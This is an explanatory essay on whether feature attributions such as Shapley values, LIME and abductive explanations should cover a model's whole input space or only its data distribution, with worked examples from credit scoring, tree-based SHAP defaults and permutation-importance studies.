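# Should explanations describe a model's whole input space or only its training data distribution?

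## What does a feature attribution measure, and on which inputs?

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each input feature a score for how much it contributed. The set of scores is also called a feature attribution. People can read the coefficients of a linear formula directly, so they mostly want these scores for models too big to read, such as a sum of a thousand decision trees. In lending, part of the demand comes from the law. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point to the notices that refused applicants receive under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

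Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant who is 22, has worked for one year and has modest savings. The bank sends her an attribution in which "years in work" has a large negative score. That score could measure how the model's output depends on the years-in-work input, for any values of the inputs. It could also measure how much the prediction changes on learning that someone has worked for one year, among the sort of people the bank built the model for. These measures can differ because features are correlated. No 22-year-old has worked for thirty years, but the model will still return a credit score for that combination. Researchers disagree about whether that output belongs in her explanation. Some hold that an explanation should cover every input on which anyone could run the model, while others would limit it to the population for which the bank built and checked the model.

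The *input space* is every combination of feature values that the model can accept, including the 22-year-old with thirty years of work. The *data distribution* is how probable each feature combination is in the population the data came from. Realistic inputs often fill only a small part of the input space, and researchers call that part the *data manifold*. They use the term loosely, because a manifold in geometry is a definite surface, while many real distributions thin out without any edge. An *off-distribution input* is one that is impossible or very improbable under the data distribution. *Extrapolation* is a model's output in a region where it had little or no training data. A fitted model returns an output for every point in the input space and doesn't mark which outputs are extrapolations.

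### Sharing out a prediction

Most of the argument concerns one family of attributions, those that use the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which a group of players earns something together and has to divide it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. To find what one employee deserves, let the employees arrive in a random order, note how much the profit rises when this one walks in, and average that rise over all possible orders. For feature attribution the players are the features and the profit is the prediction. With $d$ features in a set $N$, the score of feature $i$ is

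$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the increase from adding feature $i$ to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

The attributions then depend on $v$, the *value function*, which defines what the model "predicts" when only the features in $S$ are known. Unlike a company, which can open with half its staff, a credit model needs a value for every input, so something has to replace the missing ones. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets a short list of fairness conditions, and advocates often cite the proof in favour of these attributions. But the proof takes $v$ as given. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) argues that the uniqueness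 result loses its meaning once researchers replace missing inputs in different ways and get very different scores.

There are three main ways to fill in the unknown features. The case being explained is $x$, its known features are $x_S$, and the unknown ones are $\bar S$.

The simplest uses a *single baseline*, a fixed reference input $b$ that supplies the unknown values:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S}).$$

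For the loan applicant, $b$ might be an average customer or a row of zeros, and the choice affects the scores. Chen and colleagues construct a linear model with height, weight and gender as features, and explain its prediction for the same man twice against a baseline of zeros. Gender gets a score of 0 when "male" is coded as 0, but −10 when "male" is coded as 1 and the model is rewritten to give identical predictions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show the same sensitivity without recoding. Their model is $f = x_1x_2$, and the input being explained is $(1,1)$. Against the baseline $(0,0)$, each feature gets one half, because changing only one of them leaves the output at 0. Against $(1,0)$, $x_2$ gets all the credit because it is the only feature that differs from the baseline.

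*Marginal Shapley values* replace the one baseline by the whole population:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Here $X_{\bar S}$ comes from a randomly chosen member of the population, whatever the known features are. If only the applicant's age is known, her years in work come from a random other applicant, who may be 58. The model runs on the resulting *hybrid input*, which combines some feature values of the explained case with values from another case, and the value function averages over many such runs. Marginal Shapley values are therefore the average of single-baseline values over many baselines. They are also called "interventional", because the procedure amounts to setting some inputs by hand. Chen and colleagues stress that the intervention is on the numbers given to the model. It does not describe what would happen if the applicant actually worked for longer.

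*Conditional Shapley values* fill the slots with values that are likely given the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

If we know only her age, we now draw her years in work from the distribution among 22-year-olds. This gives the expected prediction for someone about whom we know only the features in $S$. Computing it requires an estimate of how every group of features depends on every other, which is not readily available.

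Under both the marginal and the conditional rule, the scores add up to the prediction for the case minus the average prediction.

LIME, a popular method outside this family, doesn't use game theory. It makes variations on the explained case, runs the model on them and fits a simple model, typically a linear one, whose coefficients serve as the scores. The scope of the explanation depends on how LIME makes the variations. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a catalogue of 26 explanation methods, reports that for tabular data LIME changes each feature independently of the others. For a categorical feature, it draws a value different from the case's own. For a numerical feature, it by default divides the range into bins at the quantiles, picks a different bin and draws from a truncated normal distribution inside it. For images, it covers regions with a default value such as grey. LIME can therefore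 also generate the 22-year-old with thirty years of work, and a number it draws inside a bin may not match any applicant's actual value.

### One example in full

The smallest example in which the two main rules disagree has two features and a model that ignores one of them. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a correlation of 0.8, and let the model be $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1$. The input to explain is $(1,1)$. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so each rule must divide a difference of 1 between the two features.

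| Known features | Marginal $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for $x_2$ differs. When only $x_2 = 1$ is known, the marginal rule draws $x_1$ from the entire population, where its mean is 0. The conditional rule draws $x_1$ from cases with $x_2 = 1, where its mean is 0.8 for normal variables with this correlation.

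With two features there are two possible orders, each with weight one half. The marginal values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0,$$

and the conditional values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0.8) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.8-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.4.$$

Both pairs are correct. The marginal pair $(1, 0)$ describes the formula, which does not use $x_2$, while the conditional pair $(0.6, 0.4)$ describes what the features reveal about the prediction. Someone who learns $x_2$ first can already expect a prediction of 0.8, and $x_1$ then adds only the remaining 0.2. However, the conditional pair gives a score of 0.4 to a feature that the model never uses. This breaks the *Dummy axiom*, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes the model's output.

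The same thing happens on real data. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality risk model that does not take body mass index as an input. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index high importance, because it correlates with arm circumference and systolic blood pressure, which the model does use.

Now let the correlation be any number $\rho$. Only the 0.8 in the table changes, to $\rho$, so the conditional values become $(1-\rho/2,\ \rho/2)$. At $\rho = 0$ they are $(1, 0)$, the same as the marginal values. For any model and any number of features, the two rules agree when the features are independent, because knowing some features then doesn't change the distribution of the rest. Both rules fill the slots from the same distribution, so they give the same $v(S)$ for every $S$ and the same scores.

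Sarpong and Commey also assert the converse, that the two rules give different Shapley values whenever the features are not independent. This is a little too strong for single explanations. Suppose the correlation is still 0.8, but the case explained is $(1,0)$ instead of $(1,1)$. An average $x_2$ predicts an average $x_1$, so the entry in the third row is 0 under both rules, and both give Shapley values of $(1,0)$. Dependence makes disagreement possible, but how much the rules disagree for a given applicant depends on the model and on her own values.

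The example also shows that the marginal rule can produce inputs far from real data. When only $x_1 = 1$ is known, the rule pairs that 1 with values of $x_2$ drawn from the whole population. About 95% of real cases with $x_1 = 1$ have an $x_2$ between −0.4 and 2.0, but about 38% of the values the rule draws fall outside that range. This does no harm here because the model ignores $x_2$. A model that combined the two features in a complicated way would have to extrapolate on many of those inputs, and the score would include its outputs there.

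### Three scopes that the debate runs together

An explanation can have one of three scopes: all inputs, only real inputs, or a scope in between, which is where marginal Shapley values belong. People on both sides tend to speak as if only the first two existed, and to classify marginal Shapley values under "all inputs".

The widest scope is the whole input space, which a few methods aim to cover. *Explaining by Removing* lists a 2010 method by Štrumbelj and Kononenko that fills each unknown feature with a uniform draw from its full range, so an income halfway between the lowest and the highest counts as much as a typical one. The Dummy axiom also covers the whole input space, since a feature is a dummy only if changing it makes no difference at any setting of the other features.

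Marginal Shapley values cover much less than that. Computing them means running the model only on combinations of real values, some from the explained case and the rest from one other case. With three features and one other applicant, there are eight combinations: our applicant herself, the other applicant unchanged, and six hybrids. With ten features and 100 other applicants, there are at most 102,200 hybrids, which still form a fairly small grid inside the input space. Suppose the bank's formula contained a bug that approved anyone with a declared income above a billion. No marginal Shapley value would show it unless the applicant or someone in the comparison data had declared such an income. So marginal values, commonly described as "what the model does", describe only what it does on mixtures of these particular people.

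The mixtures are also less unrealistic than critics sometimes suggest. Marginal Shapley values take all the unknown features from the same other person, so the 58-year-old's age and thirty-five years of work stay together whenever both are unknown. This breaks only the dependence between known and unknown features. A coarser variant draws each unknown feature separately from its own distribution, which also breaks the dependence among the unknown features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this worsens the problem of impossible combinations. But the analysts who compared the variants in that study rated this one the clearest, so how easily people can read an explanation evidently has little to do with how realistic its inputs are.

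The conditional rule has the narrowest scope, realistic inputs only. It runs the model on completions of the case that could plausibly describe a real person. This assumes that the case itself is realistic and that whoever computes the values has a decent estimate of the conditional distributions. With a poor estimate, even the conditional rule can run the model on unrealistic inputs.

In Sarpong and Commey's product model, a single query can fall inside one scope and outside another. Suppose that in the population $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and that both 0 and 1 occur. Then $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are impossible inputs. The marginal rule still evaluates the model at both, because each coordinate's value occurs in the population, while the conditional rule uses neither. If nobody has a 7 or a −3, neither rule uses an input such as $(7,-3)$, though the model would accept it.

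### What the software computes

Most people who use Shapley values never choose a scope, because their software sets it. The dominant tool is SHAP, a method and Python library that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. Their paper defined the value function as a conditional expectation but proposed an estimation method that computes the marginal one, as Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *shapr*. Recent papers cite it for opposite conventions. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) cites it for the interventional value function and calls that the most common choice. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) follows it in using the conditional expectation and describes that as the standard.

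Both claims are roughly right about the research literature. Of the 24 algorithms that Chen and colleagues surveyed in 2022, nine were conditional, eight marginal and five single-baseline. But in practice, Jullum and colleagues found that almost all available packages compute only marginal values. Their own package, shapr, is the main exception and concentrates on conditional ones. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, likewise describe the marginal view as dominant in recent work and in the most widely used open-source packages.

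The documented defaults mostly support this. In the SHAP library's main interface, users can supply a table of background data, which the library uses to fill in hidden features. The standard routine keeps at most 100 background rows unless the user asks for more. The GPU library cuML, part of RAPIDS, also defaults to an "independent" treatment of hidden features in its permutation version of SHAP. The tabular explainer in the Python package shapiq offers marginal, baseline and conditional ways of filling in features.

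The default is harder to state for tree models, which are common in credit scoring. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, writes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the fast algorithm for trees, default to marginal values. According to the SHAP documentation, the default since version 0.47 is "auto", which gives marginal values only if the user supplies background data and otherwise uses a rule called "tree path dependent". The tree explainer in shapiq uses the path-dependent rule by default.

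The path-dependent rule needs no background data. When it reaches a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. Surveys classify it as a conditional method, though a rough approximation, and Jullum and colleagues warn that it is often severely biased. The error is large in the correlation-0.8 example, where a tree that reproduces $f = x_1$ splits only on $x_1$. When only $x_2$ is known, the rule averages over every branch in proportion to the training data and returns the overall mean of 0, while the true conditional value is 0.8. The resulting scores are $(1,0)$, the same as the marginal method gives, even though the rule is classified as conditional.

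## Why explain a model on every possible input?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used marginal ones only as a shortcut. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations properly. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argued that this was a mistake, because marginal expectations are the right definition.

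### Setting the inputs by hand

Their argument uses the distinction in causal inference between seeing a value and setting it. Suppose three quantities $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ all influence an outcome $Y$, and a common cause makes the three correlated. Someone who observes that $X_1 = x_1$ also learns something about $X_2$ and $X_3$, so her expectation of $Y$ shifts partly because of them. Someone who sets $X_1$ to $x_1$ by hand learns nothing about the other two, which keep the distribution they had before. Judea Pearl's notation for setting a value is $do$, and in this example

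$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1,x_2,x_3]\; p(x_2,x_3)\; dx_2\, dx_3.$$

The ordinary conditional expectation uses $p(x_2,x_3 \mid x_1)$ instead of $p(x_2,x_3)$, so it mixes the effect of $X_1$ with the effects of $X_2$ and $X_3$.

Janzing and colleagues then apply this to the model itself. They separate a person's true features from the numbers that someone enters into the model. The two normally coincide, but an analyst can enter 30 for years in work when the truth is 1, and the age input stays at 22 when she does. If she sets the inputs in $S$ and leaves the others to vary as they do in the population, the expected output is

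$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

which is the marginal value function. The only causal fact in this derivation is that the inputs produce the output. Nobody has to know whether age affects savings or whether something else affects both. That no 22-year-old has worked for thirty years is a fact about people's lives, and the bank's formula doesn't contain it.

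This account of the formula is hard to fault, but $Y$ is only the model's output, not an outcome in the world, as Janzing and colleagues point out in a footnote. An applicant who sees a large negative score for "years in work" may want to know what would happen if she worked for longer, and by then she would also be older and might have saved more. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) objects that in the real world, a change in one feature may cause a change in another. The derivation still holds, but it doesn't cover these further changes. The method proposed in the paper scores a feature's total effect on the prediction and splits it into a direct part and a part that runs through other features. Using this method requires causal knowledge that the marginal rule doesn't need.

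The derivation also gives no reason to count every point in the input space. It only justifies running the model on inputs that combine values from different real people. An analyst who can set some inputs at will can set all of them, including to values that no applicant has. But the marginal rule still draws the remaining inputs from the population, because Janzing and colleagues set out to explain why one output differs from the average output, and that average is taken over a population.

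Their experiments add little to the argument. They used linear models, $f(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j x_j$, and defined the true contribution of feature $j$ as $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$. On simulated normal data with three and ten features, and on 10,299 records of smartphone measurements, marginal values were closer to the true contributions than conditional values were. But for a linear model that formula is the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal estimates could differ from it only through sampling error. The results show how far conditional values are from marginal ones, but anyone who doubted the marginal rule would also doubt this definition of the true contribution.

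### Scores for features the model ignores

The Dummy axiom leads to the same rule without relying on causality. Sundararajan and Najmi consider it natural for a feature that doesn't appear in the model's formula to score zero, and they show how badly conditional values can violate this requirement.

In one of their examples, the model is $f(x,y) = y^2$. Almost everyone in the population is $(1,1)$ or $(1,2)$, in equal numbers, and a very rare case is $(5,5)$. The average prediction is about 2.5, and the prediction for the rare case is 25. Knowing either $x=5$ or $y=5$ is enough to identify the rare case, so the conditional rule gives $v = 25$ if either is known. Each feature therefore receives about 11.25, half the difference between 25 and 2.5, although $x$ does not appear in the formula.

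Another of their examples seems worse, because the conditional scores mislead about the direction of an effect. The model is $f(x,y) = 100x + y$, and the population is split equally among $(1,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Raising $y$ from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1. Yet the conditional score of $y$ is about +16.1 for $(1,0)$ and −7.9 for $(1,1)$, so a reader would conclude that raising $y$ lowers the output. The marginal scores for the same cases are −0.67 and +0.33. The conditional scores mislead because $y=0$ occurs only with $x=1$, so $y=0$ gets credit for some of the 100 that $x=1$ adds to the output.

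Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem on real data. They fitted a linear model to the records of 442 diabetes patients, and the fitted model used only three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional Shapley values gave non-zero scores to the other seven, while single-baseline values gave them zero. They worry that if a bank has kept a feature out of its model, as required, a large score for that feature would lead an auditor to think the model uses it.

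Part of this trouble comes from estimation. Sundararajan and Najmi computed the conditional values by averaging over the training records that exactly match the explained case on the known features. With continuous features, other records hardly ever match, so a single known value picks out the case and all features get equal scores. Accepting near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be. A defender of the conditional rule can fairly attribute these faults to a crude estimator.

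That defence doesn't cover the correlation-0.8 example with $f = x_1$, where the distribution was known exactly and $x_2$ still got an attribution of 0.4. Janzing and colleagues likewise show that when two binary features are always equal, the one the model doesn't use gets half the credit, so the rule itself causes the violation.

Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that conditional values violate linearity, the requirement that the scores for a sum of two models equal the sum of their scores. This objection looks weaker. They add the models $y^2$ and $x$ from the first example and report that $y$ gets 22.5 for $y^2$ alone and 0 for $x$ alone, but 13.25 for the sum. They get this mismatch because they treat each separate model as having one feature and the sum as having two. If both features are counted as inputs to every model, $y$ gets 11.25 for $y^2$ and 2 for $x$, which add up to 13.25.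 The Dummy problem remains, because $y$ gets 2 for a model that doesn't use it.

Defenders of the conditional rule have a better answer on the Dummy axiom. Shapley's theorem concerns the value function $v$, and under the conditional rule $v$ does change when $x_2$ becomes known. Sundararajan and Najmi accept that the axioms still hold for $v$ but object that they have no natural meaning there. So the two sides disagree about whether "contributes nothing" should mean that a feature has no effect on the formula or that it carries no information about the output. The axiom adopts the first meaning when it requires the output to stay the same as the feature changes, at *every* setting of the other features, including settings that never occur. Someone who doubts that those settings matter has no reason to accept the axiom in this form, so it restates the case for explaining every possible input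 more than it supports that case.

The audit example also gives some support to each side. If gender gets a score of zero, the auditor can conclude that the formula doesn't use gender, but the predictions may still be related to gender because the model may use occupation, which is correlated with it. A conditional score could alert her to this relationship, although it wouldn't tell her which input was responsible.

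### Inputs that someone may send one day

A more practical argument is that a deployed model will run on whatever inputs it receives. Clerks mistype, a supplier changes the units of a measurement, and fraudsters look for combinations of inputs that get approved. Janzing and colleagues open their paper with image classifiers that fail badly after changes that look minor to a person. An explanation confined to realistic inputs doesn't describe the model's behaviour in any of these cases.

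*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) describes a decision tree proposed for diagnosing a form of meningitis without invasive tests, using nine features such as age, area of residence, vomiting and a stiff neck. A later analysis of which features were enough to determine the tree's answer found that it diagnoses meningitis in anyone over five who lives in a rural area, whatever their symptoms. Healthy villagers are common, but they are presumably scarce in the records of patients with suspected meningitis. Common inputs like these can be off-distribution merely because of how someone collected the data.

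This is a better reason to test models widely than to compute attributions widely, because attributions are poor at finding faults. If one hybrid in a thousand triggers an error, the average moves by only about a thousandth of the error's size. Marginal values also miss any fault triggered only by feature values absent from the comparison data, such as the approval bug for incomes above a billion. Someone looking for faults would rather have an input on which the model fails, or a proof that no such input exists.

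An operator can also reject strange inputs before they reach the model, so that its behaviour on them doesn't matter, but filters catch only the inputs their designers anticipated. A filter that checks each field separately would accept an age of 22 and thirty years of work, and so let the impossible applicant through. Critics of the wide scope add that the model's output for such an applicant may be arbitrary extrapolation, which is a poor guide to its outputs for other applicants.

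### A guarantee over every input

Researchers in logic-based explanation take the wide scope most literally. They give up scores and look for a set of features that is enough to guarantee the prediction. Let $\kappa$ be a classifier, $v$ the case to explain, $c$ its predicted class and $\mathbb{F}$ the input space. A set of features $\mathcal{X}$ is sufficient if

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\in\mathcal{X}} x_i = v_i\Bigr] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c.$$

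The features in $\mathcal{X}$ guarantee the prediction if every input that agrees with the case on those features gets the same prediction. If removing any one feature from the set would break this guarantee, the set is an *abductive explanation*, also called a minimal sufficient reason.

Suppose the bank's model approves anyone with at least ten years of work, or anyone over 30 with large savings, and rejects everyone else. Our applicant is 22, with one year of work and modest savings. Her rejection has two abductive explanations. Her years of work and her age together guarantee it, because she has worked less than ten years and is not over 30. Her years of work and her savings also guarantee it. Her age and savings do not, because the model would approve a 22-year-old with modest savings and thirty years of work.

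The definition doesn't use probabilities, so a single impossible input can invalidate an explanation. This makes it stricter than marginal Shapley values, where an unrealistic input only contributes to an average.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, used this definition to criticize Shapley values. They call a feature *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and *irrelevant* otherwise. A model with three binary features shows that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value and a relevant one a value of zero. Its output copies $x_2$ when $x_1$ is 1, and copies $x_3$ when $x_1$ is 0. For the input $(1,0,1)$ the output is 0, and the only abductive explanation consists of features 1 and 2. Feature 3 is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 1/8. For $(1,1,1)$ the output is 1, and there are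 two explanations, features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3. Feature 1 is relevant, but its Shapley value is 0. Huang and Marques-Silva also found models with four features in which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one has a value of zero. They suggest scoring features by how often they occur in abductive explanations, with more weight on the shorter ones, though the number of explanations can grow exponentially.

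The arithmetic is correct, but it bears less on scope than it may seem to. Huang and Marques-Silva assume that all eight inputs are equally likely. The features are then independent, so the marginal and conditional rules agree, and both already cover the whole input space. Feature 3 isn't a dummy, since the model copies it whenever $x_1$ is 0. Its score is 1/8 because the Shapley value also averages over orders in which $x_3$ becomes known before $x_1$. At that stage, learning that $x_3 = 1$ raises the average output from 1/2 to 3/4. Their real objection is to scoring features by averages, when they want a guarantee.

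Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, anticipate the objection that these are simply two different measures of importance. They answer by tying relevance to something people care about, adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change the prediction. An attacker who changes no more features than necessary never changes an irrelevant one, and every relevant feature belongs to some minimal attack.

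Still, an irrelevant feature can affect which attacks succeed. The attacker can flip the output at $(1,0,1)$ by changing $x_1$ to 0, because the model then outputs $x_3$, which is 1. The same change does nothing at $(1,0,0)$, where $x_3$ is 0. Having $x_3 = 1$ therefore makes the first prediction easier to overturn, and its Shapley value of 1/8 in favour of the other class seems a reasonable record of that.

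### Ruling out the winged elephant

Marques-Silva acknowledges that most logic-based work assumes all inputs to be possible, and that this is often false. His example is a classifier with one feature for an animal's order and another for whether it has wings. Bats have wings, but an explanation shouldn't have to hold for winged elephants. His remedy is a constraint $\mathcal{I}(x)$ that is true only for permitted inputs, and the guarantee then has to hold only where the constraint does:

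$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\in\mathcal{X}} x_i = v_i\Bigr] \rightarrow \bigl[\mathcal{I}(x) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c\bigr].$$

Any set that was sufficient before remains sufficient, and smaller sets may now be enough. Suppose the bank adds the constraint that nobody starts work before 16. A 22-year-old applicant can then have at most six years in work, so her age alone guarantees her rejection. The earlier explanation needed "years in work" only because it also covered impossible applicants. The shorter explanation shows that this bank rejects every 22-year-old, which the longer one did not. Narrowing the scope here makes the explanation more informative and still provides a guarantee.

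The constraints are usually unknown and difficult to find. Marques-Silva reports work that learned them as rules from the training data, and abductive explanations became smaller. But a guarantee that relies on a learned rule can fail if the rule is wrong. If the data contain no one who started work at 15, the method may rule out such people, and the explanation may then fail for a real applicant. A constraint also either allows or excludes a combination of feature values, so an allowed combination that occurs once in a million cases counts as much as the most common one.

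How much longer an explanation must be to guarantee a prediction over a wider range of inputs depends on the model. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* by explaining a neural network's predictions for 61 heart patients with 13 features each. The network adds up small components that each use one or two features, which makes guarantees easier to compute. In the first setting, the prediction had to hold only within a radius of 0.1 around the patient's feature values on a standardised scale. In the second, each free continuous feature could take any value in its range in the training data. The table gives the average explanation size as a share of all features, with the number of patient cases solved in brackets.

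| Method | Small neighbourhood | Whole admissible space |
|---|---|---|
| Refaeli and colleagues' method | 29.1% (61 of 61) | 61.2% (60 of 61) |
| Greedy removal, fixed order | 27.1% (48 of 61) | 53.5% (51 of 61) |
| Greedy removal, least sensitive features first | 34.2% (11 of 61) | 53.5% (13 of 61) |

With their own method, the average explanation grew from about four features to about eight. The two greedy baselines left many patients' cases unsolved, so their averages are less informative. Some growth was to be expected, since a method that finds the smallest set of features can never use fewer to guarantee a result over a larger region. The size of the increase is more notable, because an explanation that lists eight of thirteen features does little to narrow down which ones matter.

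However, the test doesn't compare all inputs with realistic ones. A small neighbourhood leaves out most real patients and may include unrealistic ones, while the wider setting allows impossible combinations of values but keeps each value within the training range. Refaeli and colleagues' own method also uses a stricter guarantee than usual. It lets a free feature take different values in different components of the network at once, so the prediction must stay the same even for combinations that no input could produce. This makes the computation manageable but can make the explanations longer than necessary.

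Long explanations are a common complaint about this approach. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, report that critics find guarantees over entire domains too rigid, and the resulting explanations too large or uninformative. Researchers have responded by requiring the prediction to hold only with a probability of at least $\delta$:

$$\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr) \ge \delta.$$

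If $\mathcal{D}$ is the data distribution, this is the conditional rule applied to whether the prediction stays the same, so impossible inputs have no weight, even at $\delta = 1$.

The change makes explanations harder to compute. Under the strict definition, a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, so a program can start with all the features and discard them one at a time. This no longer works under the probabilistic definition, because adding a feature can lower the probability of the output. In the three-feature model above, with all inputs equally likely, fixing $x_2 = 0$ gives the output 0 with probability 3/4, and fixing $x_3 = 1$ as well lowers that to 1/2. According to Bassan and colleagues, finding a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped is feasible for a decision tree under the strict definition but NP-hard under the probabilistic one, so no efficient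 general method is known.

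## Why keep to the data the model was trained for?

The usual reason for giving impossible inputs no weight is that the model's outputs there played no part in its training or testing. Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small,

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[L\bigl(Y, f_\theta(X)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $L$ measures how far the model's output is from the true outcome $Y$. The average is over the data distribution. If a combination of feature values never occurs, changing the model's output there leaves the average as it was. A combination that occurs once in a million cases hardly affects it.

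Suppose one credit model adds two points for each year of work. Another does the same but caps the count at the number of years since the applicant turned 16. If nobody starts work before 16, the two models score every real applicant identically. For a 22-year-old with thirty years of work, one model adds 60 points and the other adds 12, and the data give no reason to prefer either number.

For inputs unlike the training data, a model's output depends on the type of model. A linear formula continues in a straight line. A decision tree returns the average of the training cases in the same leaf as the input, and a neural network's output depends partly on the random numbers its training started from.

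### Shuffling a column

Statisticians first ran into this problem with *permutation importance*, a simpler method that Leo Breiman proposed for random forests in 2001. To score a feature, an analyst shuffles its column in the data, so that each case gets another case's value, and records how much the model's error grows. Shuffling creates the same kind of hybrid input, although the score describes the model's performance on a whole data set and a Shapley value usually describes one prediction.

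Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, tested permutation importance on simulated data where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, the sixth had a weight of 0, and the others had weights between 0.5 and 1.5. All the features were independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$. As the correlation between these two was raised, their importance in random forests and neural networks exceeded that of other features with the same weight. This didn't happen in linear models, because a feature's permutation importance there depends only on its coefficient and its own variance.

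To find the cause, Hooker and colleagues trained 100 random forests and 100 small neural networks on data with two strongly correlated features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The outcome was $x_1$ plus noise, so $x_2$ had no effect of its own. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the input space into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each box. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal in the data, a split on $x_2$ works almost as well as a split on $x_1$, and the trees use both. Each tree also assigns a box to the empty corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low. In some trees that box contains training cases with a high $x_1$, and in others it contains cases with a low $x_2$. The forest's output in the corner therefore depends on $x_2$, and shuffling $x_2$ increases the error. Away from the data, the neural networks' outputs varied much more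 from one network to the next, and this variation alone can make a feature look important.

Here, a correct score is one that matches the process that generated the data, in which $x_2$ has no effect. The score for $x_2$ is less clearly wrong as a description of the forest, because the trees do split on $x_2$.

Hooker and colleagues recommend measures that keep the model near real data. One replaces a feature's value with a draw from its distribution given the other features. Others remove or shuffle the feature, train a new model and compute the drop in accuracy. In the simulation, these measures ranked the features in roughly the same order, and all of them gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ *less* importance as the correlation rose, since each feature could then stand in for the other.

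On real data, the choice of importance measure can change which features an analyst keeps. For a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, ordinary permutation ranked temperature as important. When Hooker and colleagues shuffled temperature and then trained a new forest, temperature appeared quite unimportant. An analyst using the ordinary ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which mattered more. Retraining shows whether a new forest can predict well without temperature, but the existing forest may still rely on it, so part of this gap may have nothing to do with extrapolation.

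### How much difference it makes

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) reran the ten-feature simulation in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, using 2,000 cases and a correlation of 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_2$. They defined the true importance of $x_1$ as its importance when its new values preserve that correlation. This true importance was 0.033, compared with 0.167 when the features are independent. Ordinary permutation still gave about 0.167 for the linear model and the neural network, and a higher value for the random forest.

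Extrapolation explains only part of this. The true relationship is linear, so a well-fitted linear model's outputs are about right even on the hybrid inputs. Ordinary permutation still misses the "truth" by a factor of five for this model, because it measures a different quantity. Only the further rise for the random forest shows that its outputs away from the data are poor.

Extrapolation has a much larger effect in their other example, the Boston housing data. A linear regression with interaction terms explained about 92% of the variance in held-out prices. Yet shuffling the feature for residential zoning raised its mean squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is only about 84, so on the shuffled data the model did much worse than guessing the average price every time. When Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the increase fell to 0.72.

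Marginal Shapley values for the same model were just as strange. House 63 had a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, in thousands of dollars, but its property-tax feature got a score of 448. The scores have to add up to the prediction minus the average, which is roughly −16.5 here, so the other twelve features must have totalled about −465. Some of the hybrid inputs used to compute the property-tax score had predicted prices around −1,000, or minus one million dollars. These scores would not help an owner understand why her house was valued at 6.0.

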